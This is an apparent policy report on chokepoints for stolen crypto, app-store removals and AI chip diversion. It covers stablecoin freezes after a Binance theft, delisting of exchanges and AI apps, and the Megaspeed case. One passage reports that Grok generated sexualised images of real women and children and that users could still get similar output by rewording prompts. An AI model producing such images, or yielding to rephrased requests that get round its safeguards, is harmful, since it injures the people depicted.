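| 20:05 | The thieves began emptying the wallets and took most of the money in about 20 minutes |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the security group SEAL, contacted Tether |
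| 21:01 | Tether froze $971 million of USDT in the main receiving wallet |
| 21:04 | Circle froze $823 million of USDC |
| 21:15 | Binance publicly acknowledged a "potential security issue" |
| 22:01 | Ripple froze $40.5 million of its stablecoin, RLUSD |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial froze $27.8 million of USD1 |
| 00:08 | The Arbitrum network's Security Council took about $30 million in ether and other tokens |

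Tether's first freeze came 37 minutes after the main sweep and 23 minutes after Monahan's message. Weeks and Kharif report that Binance and the US government also asked both companies to act. The issuers were blocking addresses before the victim had publicly confirmed a problem.

Some press reports put the amount Tether froze at roughly $975 million, and others at more than $1.5 billion. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*, called the difference unresolved. TRM's timeline largely explains it, because the smaller figure is close to Tether's first freeze and the larger ones include later freezes. TRM's total for Tether is about $1.77 billion.

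The thieves kept control of one of Binance's Ethereum wallets for several hours and collected new deposits as they arrived. At 22:26 World Liberty froze the USD1 in Binance's own wallet so that the thieves could not take it.

### What the thieves paid to escape a freeze

The thieves knew that Tether and Circle could freeze the tokens. Before the freezes took effect, they sold about $325 million of USDT for ether worth $285 million, a 12% loss, according to *Binance’s $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026). They also borrowed about 19,760 ETH against $60 million of USDT on Aave, a lending service run by smart contracts, so they would still have the ether if Tether froze the USDT. Aave then restricted the affected markets.

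A 12% loss doesn't deter someone who expects to lose everything by waiting. The tracing firm Bitquery estimates that bad prices cost the thieves about $119 million in all. Arbitrage traders and their bots took half of that, and much of the rest went to Ethereum's block builders and validators and to people who supply money to trading pools. The firms that took the other side of the orders kept about $6.7 million.

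Those firms were intermediaries too. They bought stolen tokens within minutes of the theft, and TRM argues that checking addresses in real time could have warned them. The lab points out that it isn't clear whether they had any legal duty to refuse. The firms trade automatically, and software that can price a $10 million order in a second could also look up where the tokens came from, even though twenty minutes is little time for a compliance officer to spot a stolen token.

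### Why so much less was frozen after Bybit

By 3 November, Binance reported that about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion affected had been stopped. Elliptic also counts $2.85 billion and puts the share at 44%. Thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and the FBI also blamed that theft on TraderTraitor. Some weeks later, other companies had frozen only about $43 million of it, or 3%.

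The Bybit thieves took almost nothing but ether and closely related tokens, as TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* describes. Ether has no issuer, so there was nobody for Bybit to ring. Binance lost a much more varied collection of assets, and it's possible to see what happened to each kind:

| | Stablecoins taken from Binance | Ether taken from Binance | Bybit's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | About $2.7 billion | 8,426 ETH | About $43 million |
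| Not stopped | About $0.7 billion | More than 420,000 ETH | Nearly $1.5 billion |
| Share stopped | Nearly 80% | About 2% | About 3% |

The shares for Binance are approximate because they are calculated from TRM's early counts. The stablecoins that got away include the $325 million the thieves sold, $300 million they moved into another lending service, and $48 million of RLUSD they sold before Ripple acted. The ether includes some they bought or borrowed after the theft. Even so, the response to the Binance theft did no better with ether than the response to the Bybit theft. If the whole $6.36 billion had been in ether, a 2% success rate would have stopped about $130 million.

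Novaknown slightly overstates its conclusion that the response did not make the difference between the two cases. Until recently Circle froze tokens only after a court order, and Weeks and Kharif say the process could take so long that the order came too late to be useful. The thieves needed only about 20 minutes to sell $325 million. If Circle had kept to that rule in October, they could have sold the $823 million in Circle's tokens as they sold the USDT, though probably at increasingly worse prices.

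Thieves who have a choice will presumably take ether and bitcoin next time, but leaving stablecoins behind would mean giving up a lot of money, because exchanges hold what their customers deposit and customers like dollars. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* attributes $7.4 billion of thefts in 2026 to North Korea, 85% of what hackers took worldwide. Even after losing nearly half the Binance haul, the thieves had more left than they took from Bybit.

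### Arbitrum's council and THORChain's validators

Ripple could freeze its stablecoin, but it could do nothing about the $296 million the thieves also took in XRP, another coin closely associated with the company. The one notable seizure of ether happened on Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper. Ether on Arbitrum is a claim on real ether held in a contract on the main Ethereum chain. Arbitrum's Security Council can change the network's rules in an emergency if nine of its twelve elected members agree.

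The council used that power to move 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens out of the thieves' wallet without the thieves' signature. Ethereum has no such committee. The council exists mainly to repair dangerous faults quickly, and many users probably didn't think of it as a body that could take their coins. The next time a court asks it to move someone else's coins, the council will have to account for this precedent.

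THORChain's operators, by contrast, decided not to block the money stolen from Bybit. THORChain lets people swap coins on one blockchain for coins on another without an exchange, and the validators who run the network share the fees. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) asked private companies and crypto services to block transactions involving the stolen money. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 72% of the stolen ether went through THORChain while being converted to bitcoin.

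Three validators voted to halt trading in ether, but others reversed the vote within minutes, and one of the main developers left the project. Supporters of the reversal argued that a network that blocks one set of users will soon face demands to block others. That's a reasonable worry, given how quickly sanctions lists grow. But THORChain can stop trading when its validators choose to, and it did so in 2021 after thieves attacked the network itself. Unlike Tornado Cash, THORChain had validators who could have stopped the transactions, but they chose not to, and they earned money from the swaps.

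### The money by December 2026

The Binance thieves moved the funds slowly at first, then much faster. On 7 November, Elliptic found that they had converted about $175 million of other assets into roughly 2,300 BTC but had not moved the stolen bitcoin or most of the ether, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reports that two weeks later they had mixed at least 2,310 BTC, about 90% of it in four days, and had moved out 488,000 ETH.

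In a coinjoin, a form of mixing, many bitcoin users combine their payments into one transaction that pays out equal amounts. A coordinator assembles the transaction but never holds the coins. *Binance hack* (Reiner, 2026) cites Elliptic as saying that Kruw, a coordinator for users of the Wasabi Wallet software, is mixing nearly all the stolen funds and refuses to block them. Coordinators can reject coins. The company that built Wasabi began rejecting some in 2022, but it closed its coordinator in 2024, and independent ones took over.

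The amount mixed was about an eighth of the 18,270 BTC that TRM had traced to the thieves in October. Falling prices may have cost them more than any effort to seize their ether. ETH fell from around $2,300 at the time of the theft to less than $1,500 in early December, a loss of roughly $350 million if they still held their 420,000 ETH.

American authorities have meanwhile gone to court over some of the frozen funds. On 12 November the Justice Department said it had permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, out of $2.7 billion frozen by then. The government usually then files a claim, and a judge decides who is entitled to the money (Associated Press, *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency*, 2026). On 23 November prosecutors filed for about $1.17 billion, all of it in USDC according to *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto* (Casiano, 2026). Circle must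 therefore have frozen a good deal more after its first $823 million.

The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) says the United States has helped in "freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of more than $2.9 billion. Bureaucracy Times notes that the department gives no breakdown, and that the same tokens can be frozen, then seized, then returned. The $2.9 billion total already includes the $1.17 billion.

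Binance received the first recovered money on 2 December, when BitGo transferred $27.8 million of frozen USD1 to it after a court in Abu Dhabi's financial centre had approved a freezing injunction, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). That is 1% of what the issuers had frozen and less than half a percent of what the thieves took, so the freezes have so far kept more money from the thieves than they have returned. Binance said on 12 November that it had replaced all the stolen assets (Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*), so customers did not have to wait for the recovery, and the remaining claim is mostly Binance's.

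### When the frozen holder has done nothing wrong

Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, warns that an ordinary trade between two people can expose an innocent holder to a freeze. Suppose a man sells his car for 8,000 USDT, not knowing the tokens are stolen. Investigators trace them, and Tether freezes his address without warning or a hearing. He has lost the car and can't use the money, and he has to persuade a company in El Salvador that he knew nothing about the theft.

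Critics also say the decisions are inconsistent. Weeks and Kharif report complaints that Tether lets some suspect tokens go and holds others indefinitely, and customers told them it sometimes charges a fee to return money. The lab is uneasy that a project linked to the president's family can freeze people's money, although few would object to how it used that power in October.

Circle's old policy of freezing funds only under a court order was one answer to the objection, because a judge had at least looked at the evidence and the company wasn't deciding whose money was suspect. Tether has pointed to its work with law enforcement, and after the theft its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, said its main priority was "protecting the industry and our partners". There is a strong practical argument for acting before a court does, since the wallets would already have been empty if a judge had taken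 a day to rule on 29 October.

Under the GENIUS Act, an order that an issuer has to obey must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and the holder must have some way to get the order reviewed. These safeguards don't cover a freeze that the issuer makes on its own judgement after a message from a researcher.

It would help if each emergency freeze lapsed after a set time unless a court confirmed it. American prosecutors had court authorisation for more than $1.2 billion of the Binance money within two weeks, so a one-month limit would not have released that money. The limit would help the man who sold his car, because he can't afford a lawyer to recover $8,000 and would otherwise depend on Tether to answer his emails.

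## App stores: removing offshore exchanges and AI apps country by country

Apple and Google can stop people in one country from downloading an offshore company's app, but they have no control over its customers' money, so they have less power over the company than Tether has over a wallet. India, the Philippines and South Korea have all tried to block foreign crypto exchanges this way. Regulators and politicians have since asked the two stores to remove AI apps, including the chatbots DeepSeek, from China, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. After the American gambling ban of 2006, operators listed in London left the market to protect their listings, while many others stayed. Removing an app should likewise work on companies that want to do business lawfully in the country but have little effect on others.

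### What delisting stops

An app store keeps a separate catalogue for each country. When Apple delists an exchange's app in India, people with Indian accounts can no longer download it, but those with Singaporean accounts still can. Delisting can also block updates. When Google acted against 17 exchanges in South Korea, people there could neither install the apps nor update existing copies, according to MLex (2025).

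Copies of an app that are already installed usually keep working after it is removed from a store. Apple and Google took TikTok out of their American stores for nearly four weeks in early 2025, and people who already had the app could keep using it except for a few hours when TikTok shut itself down. An old copy gradually becomes less useful as the company changes its systems. It also becomes less safe because the developer can't fix its security faults, which puts users' savings at risk if they keep them on an exchange.

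Removing an exchange's app from a store doesn't take down its website, so customers can still open the site in a browser unless the government also makes internet providers block it. Android users can also install apps directly from a developer, which iPhone users mostly can't do outside places such as the EU and Japan that make Apple allow other stores. A removal by Apple is therefore harder to get around, but around 95% of phones in India run Android.

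### Why Apple and Google comply

In April 2024 Apple removed WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese app store on the orders of the country's internet regulator, and said it was obliged to do so (Gurman and Zheng, 2024, *Apple removes Meta-owned WhatsApp and Threads from its China app store*). Apple has staff, shops and suppliers in China, so Beijing can hurt it in ways that India cannot hurt an exchange with no Indian office. The American law against TikTok exposed app stores to penalties of up to $5,000 per user.

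App stores lose very little money by removing an exchange's app, because they take a commission on many digital purchases but not on crypto trades. Removal is also simple when a regulator supplies a list of names. The store only has to act as a bouncer, in Kraakman's sense, shutting out those on the list without investigating anyone.

### India blocks nine exchanges

India requires an exchange that serves Indians to register with its Financial Intelligence Unit even if it has no office there, as LatestLY's *FIU issues notice to 9 offshore crypto platforms* explains. On 28 December 2023 the unit sent notices to nine exchanges that had not registered. NDTV's *Centre Issues Notices To 9 Offshore Crypto Platforms* (2023) names them as Binance, KuCoin, Huobi, Kraken, Gate.io, Bittrex, Bitstamp, MEXC Global and Bitfinex. Bittrex had stopped trading worldwide earlier that month.

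By 10 January eight exchanges' apps had gone from Apple's Indian store. Bloomberg's *India Widens Curbs on Offshore Crypto Exchanges Like Binance* (2024) cites anonymous sources who said the IT ministry had directed Apple to remove them in a request that wasn't public. AppleInsider's *Apple removes nine cryptocurrency apps from India App Store* found that OKX's app was gone even though the exchange wasn't on the list of those sent notices, and that Bitstamp, which was listed, was still in the store. Google removed apps too, and on 12 January the government blocked the websites.

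Indians had a strong reason to use offshore exchanges, which did not withhold tax. Since July 2022, India has required 1% of most crypto sales to be withheld as an advance on tax. This applies to the full value of the sale, not just the profit. Gautam and Sharma (2024) calculate in *Taxes and Takedowns* that a trader who turns over the same money 200 times in a month has about 90% of it withheld, and may wait almost 18 months for a refund. More than 90% of Indian trading had moved to offshore exchanges.

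Four sources have data on what happened after the block: Gautam and Sharma, Deccan Herald's *Regulatory action ushers domestic crypto revival*, Moneycontrol's *Crypto trading volumes in top Indian exchanges drop 21%*, and The Week's *Unwelcome regulations, high taxes push more Indians to offshore crypto exchanges* (2024). The Week reports an update from the Esya Centre, the Delhi think tank that published Gautam and Sharma's study.

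| What they measured | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits, as one industry executive described them | One week early in the crackdown | Up 800% | Deccan Herald |
| Trading on the top Indian exchanges | December 2023 to January 2024 | Down 21% | Moneycontrol |
| Peer-to-peer trading, in which users buy coins from each other | Immediately after the block | Down 5% | Gautam and Sharma |
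| Peer-to-peer trading | Later, up to the end of March 2024 | Rose to almost five times its level before the block | Gautam and Sharma |
| Web traffic to the nine exchanges | January to October 2024 | Up 57% | The Week |
| Web traffic to Indian exchanges | January to October 2024 | Down 34% | The Week |

The first two rows can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Many people moved their coins to Indian exchanges in January, as Bloomberg also reported in *Binance Loses India Traders to Local Firms It Recently Dominated* (2024). The 1% deduction applies only when people sell coins, not when they move them, so they could deposit a lot and trade very little.

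The later figures suggest that the block soon wore off. The Esya Centre says users got round it with VPNs and copies of the blocked sites, or moved to exchanges that India had not named. But the 57% rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because it starts in January, when the block had just sent people to Indian exchanges and some rebound was likely anyway. Binance had also registered and returned by August, so some of October's visits to "blocked" exchanges were to a lawful one. The jump in peer-to-peer trading came as the price of bitcoin rose by more than half, which would have increased trading in any case. Gautam and Sharma also used data from the Indian crypto industry's association and recommend cutting the 1% rate to 0.01%, as the industry wants.

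However, the centre also put offshore platforms' share of Indian trading at over 60% between December 2023 and October 2024, according to ThePrint. If that share is comparable with the earlier one of more than 90%, Indian exchanges had won back a good deal of business.

It didn't stop offshore trading from growing. A November 2025 estimate carried by Taxindiaonline puts the volume at 4.9 trillion rupees (about $56 billion) between October 2024 and October 2025, up 85% on the year before. But the total it uses for the year before matches the Esya Centre's figure for December 2023 to October 2024, which covers at most eleven months, so the annual rise was probably nearer 70%.

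### Which exchanges came back

KuCoin and Binance registered in 2024. KuCoin paid a fine of about $41,000. Binance paid about $2.25 million, which was small compared with the $4.3 billion it had just agreed to pay the United States. OKX told its Indian customers to close their accounts.

KuCoin also began withholding the 1% tax in March 2024. At the end of that year it was the only registered foreign exchange that did, and it handled less than 5% of Indians' offshore trading, according to crypto.news' *India risks losing $2b in tax revenue as crypto traders shift*. Registration brings an exchange under India's money-laundering rules, but it doesn't require a local subsidiary or ensure that the exchange collects tax. The largest exchange therefore met the requirements in India's notices, but India had much less success collecting the tax that had led many traders to move offshore.

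### The Philippines and South Korea

The Philippines gave Binance less of a choice. In March 2024 it moved to block the exchange's website, and on 19 April its Securities and Exchange Commission wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove the apps. The Philippine SEC's *SEC moves to remove Binance app in Google, Apple app store* (2024) says continued access threatened the security of Filipino investors' money. The central bank had paused applications for new crypto licences in 2022, according to BitPinas' *Just In*, so Binance couldn't have applied for one, and removing the app could only push it out. It isn't clear whether either store agreed.

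South Korea had tried warnings for years. Its Financial Intelligence Unit, KoFIU, told foreign exchanges in July 2021 that they had to register if they sought Korean customers. In August 2022 it reported 16 of them to investigators because they had Korean-language websites, ran promotions for Koreans and let people buy crypto by credit card (KoFIU 2022). BitPinas' *South Korea Successfully Pushes Google and Apple to Block 28 Crypto Exchanges* lists the 17 exchanges that Google blocked in March 2025. Twelve of the 16 are on that list, so the referral had evidently not persuaded those 12 to register. At least one of the other four, AAX, had collapsed in the meantime.

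Apple blocked 14 apps on 11 April, including KuCoin and MEXC, according to The Block's *South Korea pushes Apple to remove 14 unregistered crypto apps* (2025). CoinDesk (2025) reports that MEXC then said it was reviewing what it needed to do, and KuCoin said it would cooperate with any requirements. Neither exchange promised to register, and it is unclear how many Korean customers they kept.

KuCoin had registered in India only a year earlier, so its response can't simply reflect a general attitude to regulators. The Indian fine was small, and the rules there let KuCoin keep much the same business. In South Korea an exchange needs a security certificate and, if it wants to offer trading in won, a local bank willing to provide accounts in customers' real names. Very few exchanges have found such a bank. Binance entered the country by buying a local exchange, Gopax, in a deal the regulator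 approved in October 2025.

A company will comply only if it wants the market enough to meet the regulator's demands, and some exchanges don't seem willing to do so in either India or South Korea. In October 2025, India sent notices to 25 more exchanges, including CoinW, Phemex and Poloniex, all of which South Korea had already blocked.

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek became one of the most downloaded apps in the world in January 2025. Data regulators soon asked what happened to the conversations and personal details the app sent to China. The company responded differently in each of three countries.

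In Italy, the DeepSeek app disappeared from both stores at the end of January, after the regulator had asked for information. DeepSeek told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated. It suspended new downloads in February on the regulator's recommendation, changed its privacy policy, and returned to the stores in late April. During the suspension, Koreans who already had the app could still use it, and anyone could use DeepSeek's service through a browser.

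Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek on 6 May to remove its app from the German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner 2025). The Act requires the stores to review these reports promptly but lets them decide whether to remove the app. Neither is known to have removed it in response.

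Kamp objected that Chinese authorities have wide powers to access data held by Chinese companies, as Matussek reported in *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany*. DeepSeek can't change Chinese law. It could try to keep its free app in Germany's app stores by storing German users' data in Europe, but that would be expensive for one country, costing far more than rewriting its privacy policy for South Korea did.

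There is little good evidence on whether the removals reduced use. Korean news reports described daily use of DeepSeek's app falling steeply in early February 2025, before the suspension, as initial curiosity faded. A fall after the suspension would therefore not by itself show that the suspension caused it. People can also download DeepSeek's models and run them without the app.

### Grok and the threat of removal

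In January 2026, people on Musk's social network X were using Grok to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem. *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, also cites reports that the Grok app had produced more than 70 sexualised images of children since August.

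Apple did not comment publicly at the time. It later told the senators that it had found that both apps broke its rules and had demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected xAI's first fix because the changes "didn't go far enough" and threatened to remove Grok. After further discussions, it approved a later version (MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026)). This account comes from a letter that NBC News obtained.

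Three countries blocked Grok themselves. Indonesia did so on 10 January and Malaysia the next day (Berry 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The Philippines followed on 15 January. According to the Lowy Institute, the countries would restore access once X and xAI obeyed local law and improved their safeguards.

The blocks on Grok were brief. The Philippines agreed to restore access within a week, after the developer promised to remove its image-manipulation tools there (Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026)). Malaysia lifted its block after nearly two weeks. Indonesia lifted its block around the start of February and said it would keep checking X's new measures (The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026)).

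MacRumors overstates Apple's role by calling it the instigator of the changes. The letter is Apple's own account, written to senators who had urged it to remove both apps, and several governments were pressuring xAI in the same weeks. Apple's threat, which worked without Apple having to remove anything, was probably still the most serious, because losing the iPhone store would have hurt xAI far more than losing three national markets.

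This partly worked. NBC found that far fewer of these images appeared on X, but that Grok could still make similar ones for users who changed their wording. X replied that it strictly prohibits such images and has extensive safeguards. Apple could make xAI submit a better version of the app, but it couldn't see everything the model would produce once people used it.

### Apps that hide what they do

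Small developers have since caused the stores more trouble than xAI did. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs (Tate 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple removed several of them (Pal 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*).

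But in November investigators exposed a network of hundreds of AI apps, some of which hid the same kind of tool behind ordinary features to get past Apple's reviewers. Apple removed 19 of them, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). A reviewer who sees a photo editor has little reason to reject it, just as a bank has little reason to block a payment that appears to be for golf balls. These developers also have no well-known name to protect, and can resubmit the tool as a different app.

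Apple dealt with Grok more gently, giving it a private warning and several chances. xAI's size may partly explain this, but a better reason is that most people use Grok lawfully, while a nudify app has hardly any lawful use.

### Censors for every government

The same procedure can remove apps that people have a right to use. Apple removed WhatsApp from its Chinese app store because the Chinese government regarded it as a security risk. India's request about the exchanges was secret, so the public couldn't see what legal grounds it gave or why the OKX app disappeared.

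American officials have also demanded that Apple remove an app. Mark Hodges made the app, Eyes Up, for sharing videos of operations by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A judge found that the demands had probably violated Hodges's right to free speech, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026). FIRE, the free-speech group that brought the case, reports in *VICTORY* that the government agreed in November 2026 to a permanent court order against further censorship of the app.

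The order restrains federal officials, not Apple. Apple maintains that it removed a similar app, ICEBlock, because of safety concerns (AppleInsider, *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker*, 2026). Because a private company may choose what to sell, a developer may have nobody to sue if an official hints that an app should be removed instead of ordering it. American free-speech law does not help against requests from the Chinese or Indian government.

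On the German case, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should become "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complicated privacy disputes. It also warns that a non-binding notice could lead to an app being treated as illegal in one EU country and lawful in another. Kamp can fairly answer that she asked DeepSeek first and was ignored, and that a regulator needs some way to act against a company with no office in Europe.

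A store can check in a minute whether an exchange is on KoFIU's published list of registered exchanges. But deciding whether a chatbot's data transfers to China break European law takes evidence and legal argument, and a cautious company will simply remove the app instead. Stores could reasonably delist an unregistered exchange at a regulator's request, as long as they publish the request, and insist on a court order before removing a chatbot over a disputed point of law.

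## Chip vendors: Nvidia, Megaspeed and smuggled servers

Nvidia has little control over a chip once it has delivered it, whereas an app store can withdraw an app long after people start using it. Nvidia can threaten to refuse a sale, and the threat is serious because it designs most advanced AI chips and no other supplier could quickly replace it. But it seldom sells directly to the firm that will use the chip, so it often can't tell whom to refuse. In 2026 that problem became a national scandal in the US over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of sending Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

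### From Nvidia to the data centre

A chip usually changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia sells it to a server maker such as Gigabyte of Taiwan, which typically puts eight chips in a server or 72 in a rack. A cloud company buys the machine, directly or from a local reseller, and often installs it in space leased from a data-centre operator that supplies the power and cooling.

Each firm knows its own customer fairly well and the next one much less.

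| Firm | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | The server maker, and often the name of the intended buyer | Where the machine is a year later |
| Server maker | The buyer, the delivery address and the serial numbers | Whether the buyer sends the machine on |
| Reseller or cloud company | Who takes delivery, and who rents the chips | Who really owns a customer that hides its owners |
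| Data-centre operator | Whether the racks are full and how much power they use | Who is logging in |

The reseller or cloud company therefore has the best view, but it is also the firm most likely to be complicit in a diversion. Gigabyte asks its customers to promise in writing that they won't send servers to unauthorised destinations, and tells them not to rent computing to Chinese-backed firms, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The written promise doesn't screen out dishonest buyers, because they can sign it too.

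### What the export rules demand

American export controls apply to a chip at every step of this supply chain, so a Malaysian reseller needs the same permission as Nvidia to send one to Shanghai. Washington licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but not sales of the newer Blackwell generation.

Until November 2026, the large gap in the licensing rules was Southeast Asia. A company based in China, or with a Chinese parent, needed a licence wherever it operated. A genuinely Singaporean or Malaysian buyer generally did not, so a smuggler could avoid the requirement by using a buyer that looked local.

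On 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, closed part of that gap with a new rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Exporters and data centres must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

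The rule adds a worldwide control on rented computing, which had been a mostly legal way for Chinese firms to use these chips abroad. A seller now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts as about 15,800 units. About 760 H100s would reach the threshold, as would less than half as many Blackwell chips.

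A data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later takes on Chinese customers above that level. A data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. If it misses the deadline, it risks losing access to new chips.

Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a firm deliberately avoids finding out. Nvidia therefore can't escape liability simply by never asking, but it is still hard to prove what a salesperson suspected two years ago about a customer's customer.

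The five-country list has the same weakness as Europe's lists of Russian crypto platforms: a smuggler can set up in a country that isn't listed. The rule lets Commerce add that country, but Commerce has to notice the move first. Commerce can also impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on a country whose government tolerates evasion. That is a strong threat to a country hoping to build data centres. Malaysia and Singapore had begun talking about closer cooperation before the rule appeared.

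### Megaspeed's four-day approval

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). That is very little time to find out who is behind a new company. Megaspeed went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, Bloomberg reports.

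Megaspeed began as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese games company. If it still had a Chinese parent, it would have needed a licence for every advanced chip it bought, even chips that stayed in Malaysia. American investigators have therefore been looking into two possible offences, each of which needs its own evidence: concealing a Chinese owner and smuggling chips into China.

The inquiry began in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since told the Senate that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because it seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors look at all the boxes. That may well be right, but Nvidia also knew by then that the government was asking about Megaspeed.

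The no-sell list bound only Nvidia. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, and that Gigabyte's server unit was among its suppliers. Some later imports may have been old orders, or equipment that the export rules don't cover. But a server maker with Nvidia chips in stock could in principle keep selling to a company that Nvidia had dropped, and no law forbade it until the United States put Megaspeed on its own list.

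### Empty racks and a server in Shanghai

Early in 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) quotes a senior Indonesian official who said the police found server racks that had apparently never been unpacked, but no AI chips. The official said that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed bought had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet.

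The claim comes from one anonymous official, and the police declined to comment, so it is weaker evidence than an inventory from a named investigator would be. The location also matters, because Megaspeed uses two sites in Indonesia: a shared office on the fifth floor of a Jakarta office block and rented space in a data centre about 45 km away. Empty racks would be much harder to explain in the data centre than in the office, where nobody would expect to find thousands of AI chips running. Soeriaatmadja's article mentions a search of the office but also one at the industrial estate where the data centre is.

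The evidence from Shanghai is stronger on the server's presence in China than on Megaspeed's involvement. In late November Bloomberg reported that Chinese firms had installed a Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg identified the system from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte checked the numbers and found that it had shipped the system to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, but said it did not know how it had reached China. The company would not name the customer or say whether it had ever sold to Megaspeed. It believed it had since made smaller shipments to the same buyer.

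At least one rack of banned chips went from Taiwan to Malaysia to China, but nobody has publicly shown that Megaspeed took it there. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025, before the rack was moved.

The serial numbers worked well as evidence, but only after about a year and only because someone in China had recorded them in documents that reporters could obtain. Days earlier, Reuters had found similar records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment as security for loans. Much of the equipment was registered at the same Shanghai site. At around $3 million per 72-chip rack, $270 million would buy 90 racks, or roughly 6,500 chips, though the equipment may well include other things.

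Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The ministry added that it had never cleared either company. Singapore has discussed the case with US officials. Megaspeed has promised an audit to account for all its restricted chips, which could answer many of the open questions if outsiders can check it.

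### The blacklist and the landlord

On 23 November Commerce announced it was adding Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Officials will normally refuse licences to supply them. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies are, or will become, involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that this falls short of a finding that any diversion took place.

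A listing on those terms is quicker than a prosecution, and speed was needed, but this one came seventeen months after Nvidia's own refusal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that Lutnick had been careful not to upset China. The sources quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) also disagree about how far the listing reaches. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that it lacked the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods, and nearly all AI chips are foreign-made. BIS replied that its general rules on advanced chips already cover them wherever they are made. BIS probably has the better argument, since those rules have no geographical limit, but a footnote would have removed the doubt.

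Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts of capacity, enough for perhaps 10,000 AI chips, from DayOne, a large Singapore data-centre operator. The listing quickly led DayOne to end the contract, although it did not strictly require this. DayOne began telling its lenders of the decision on 24 November, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources.

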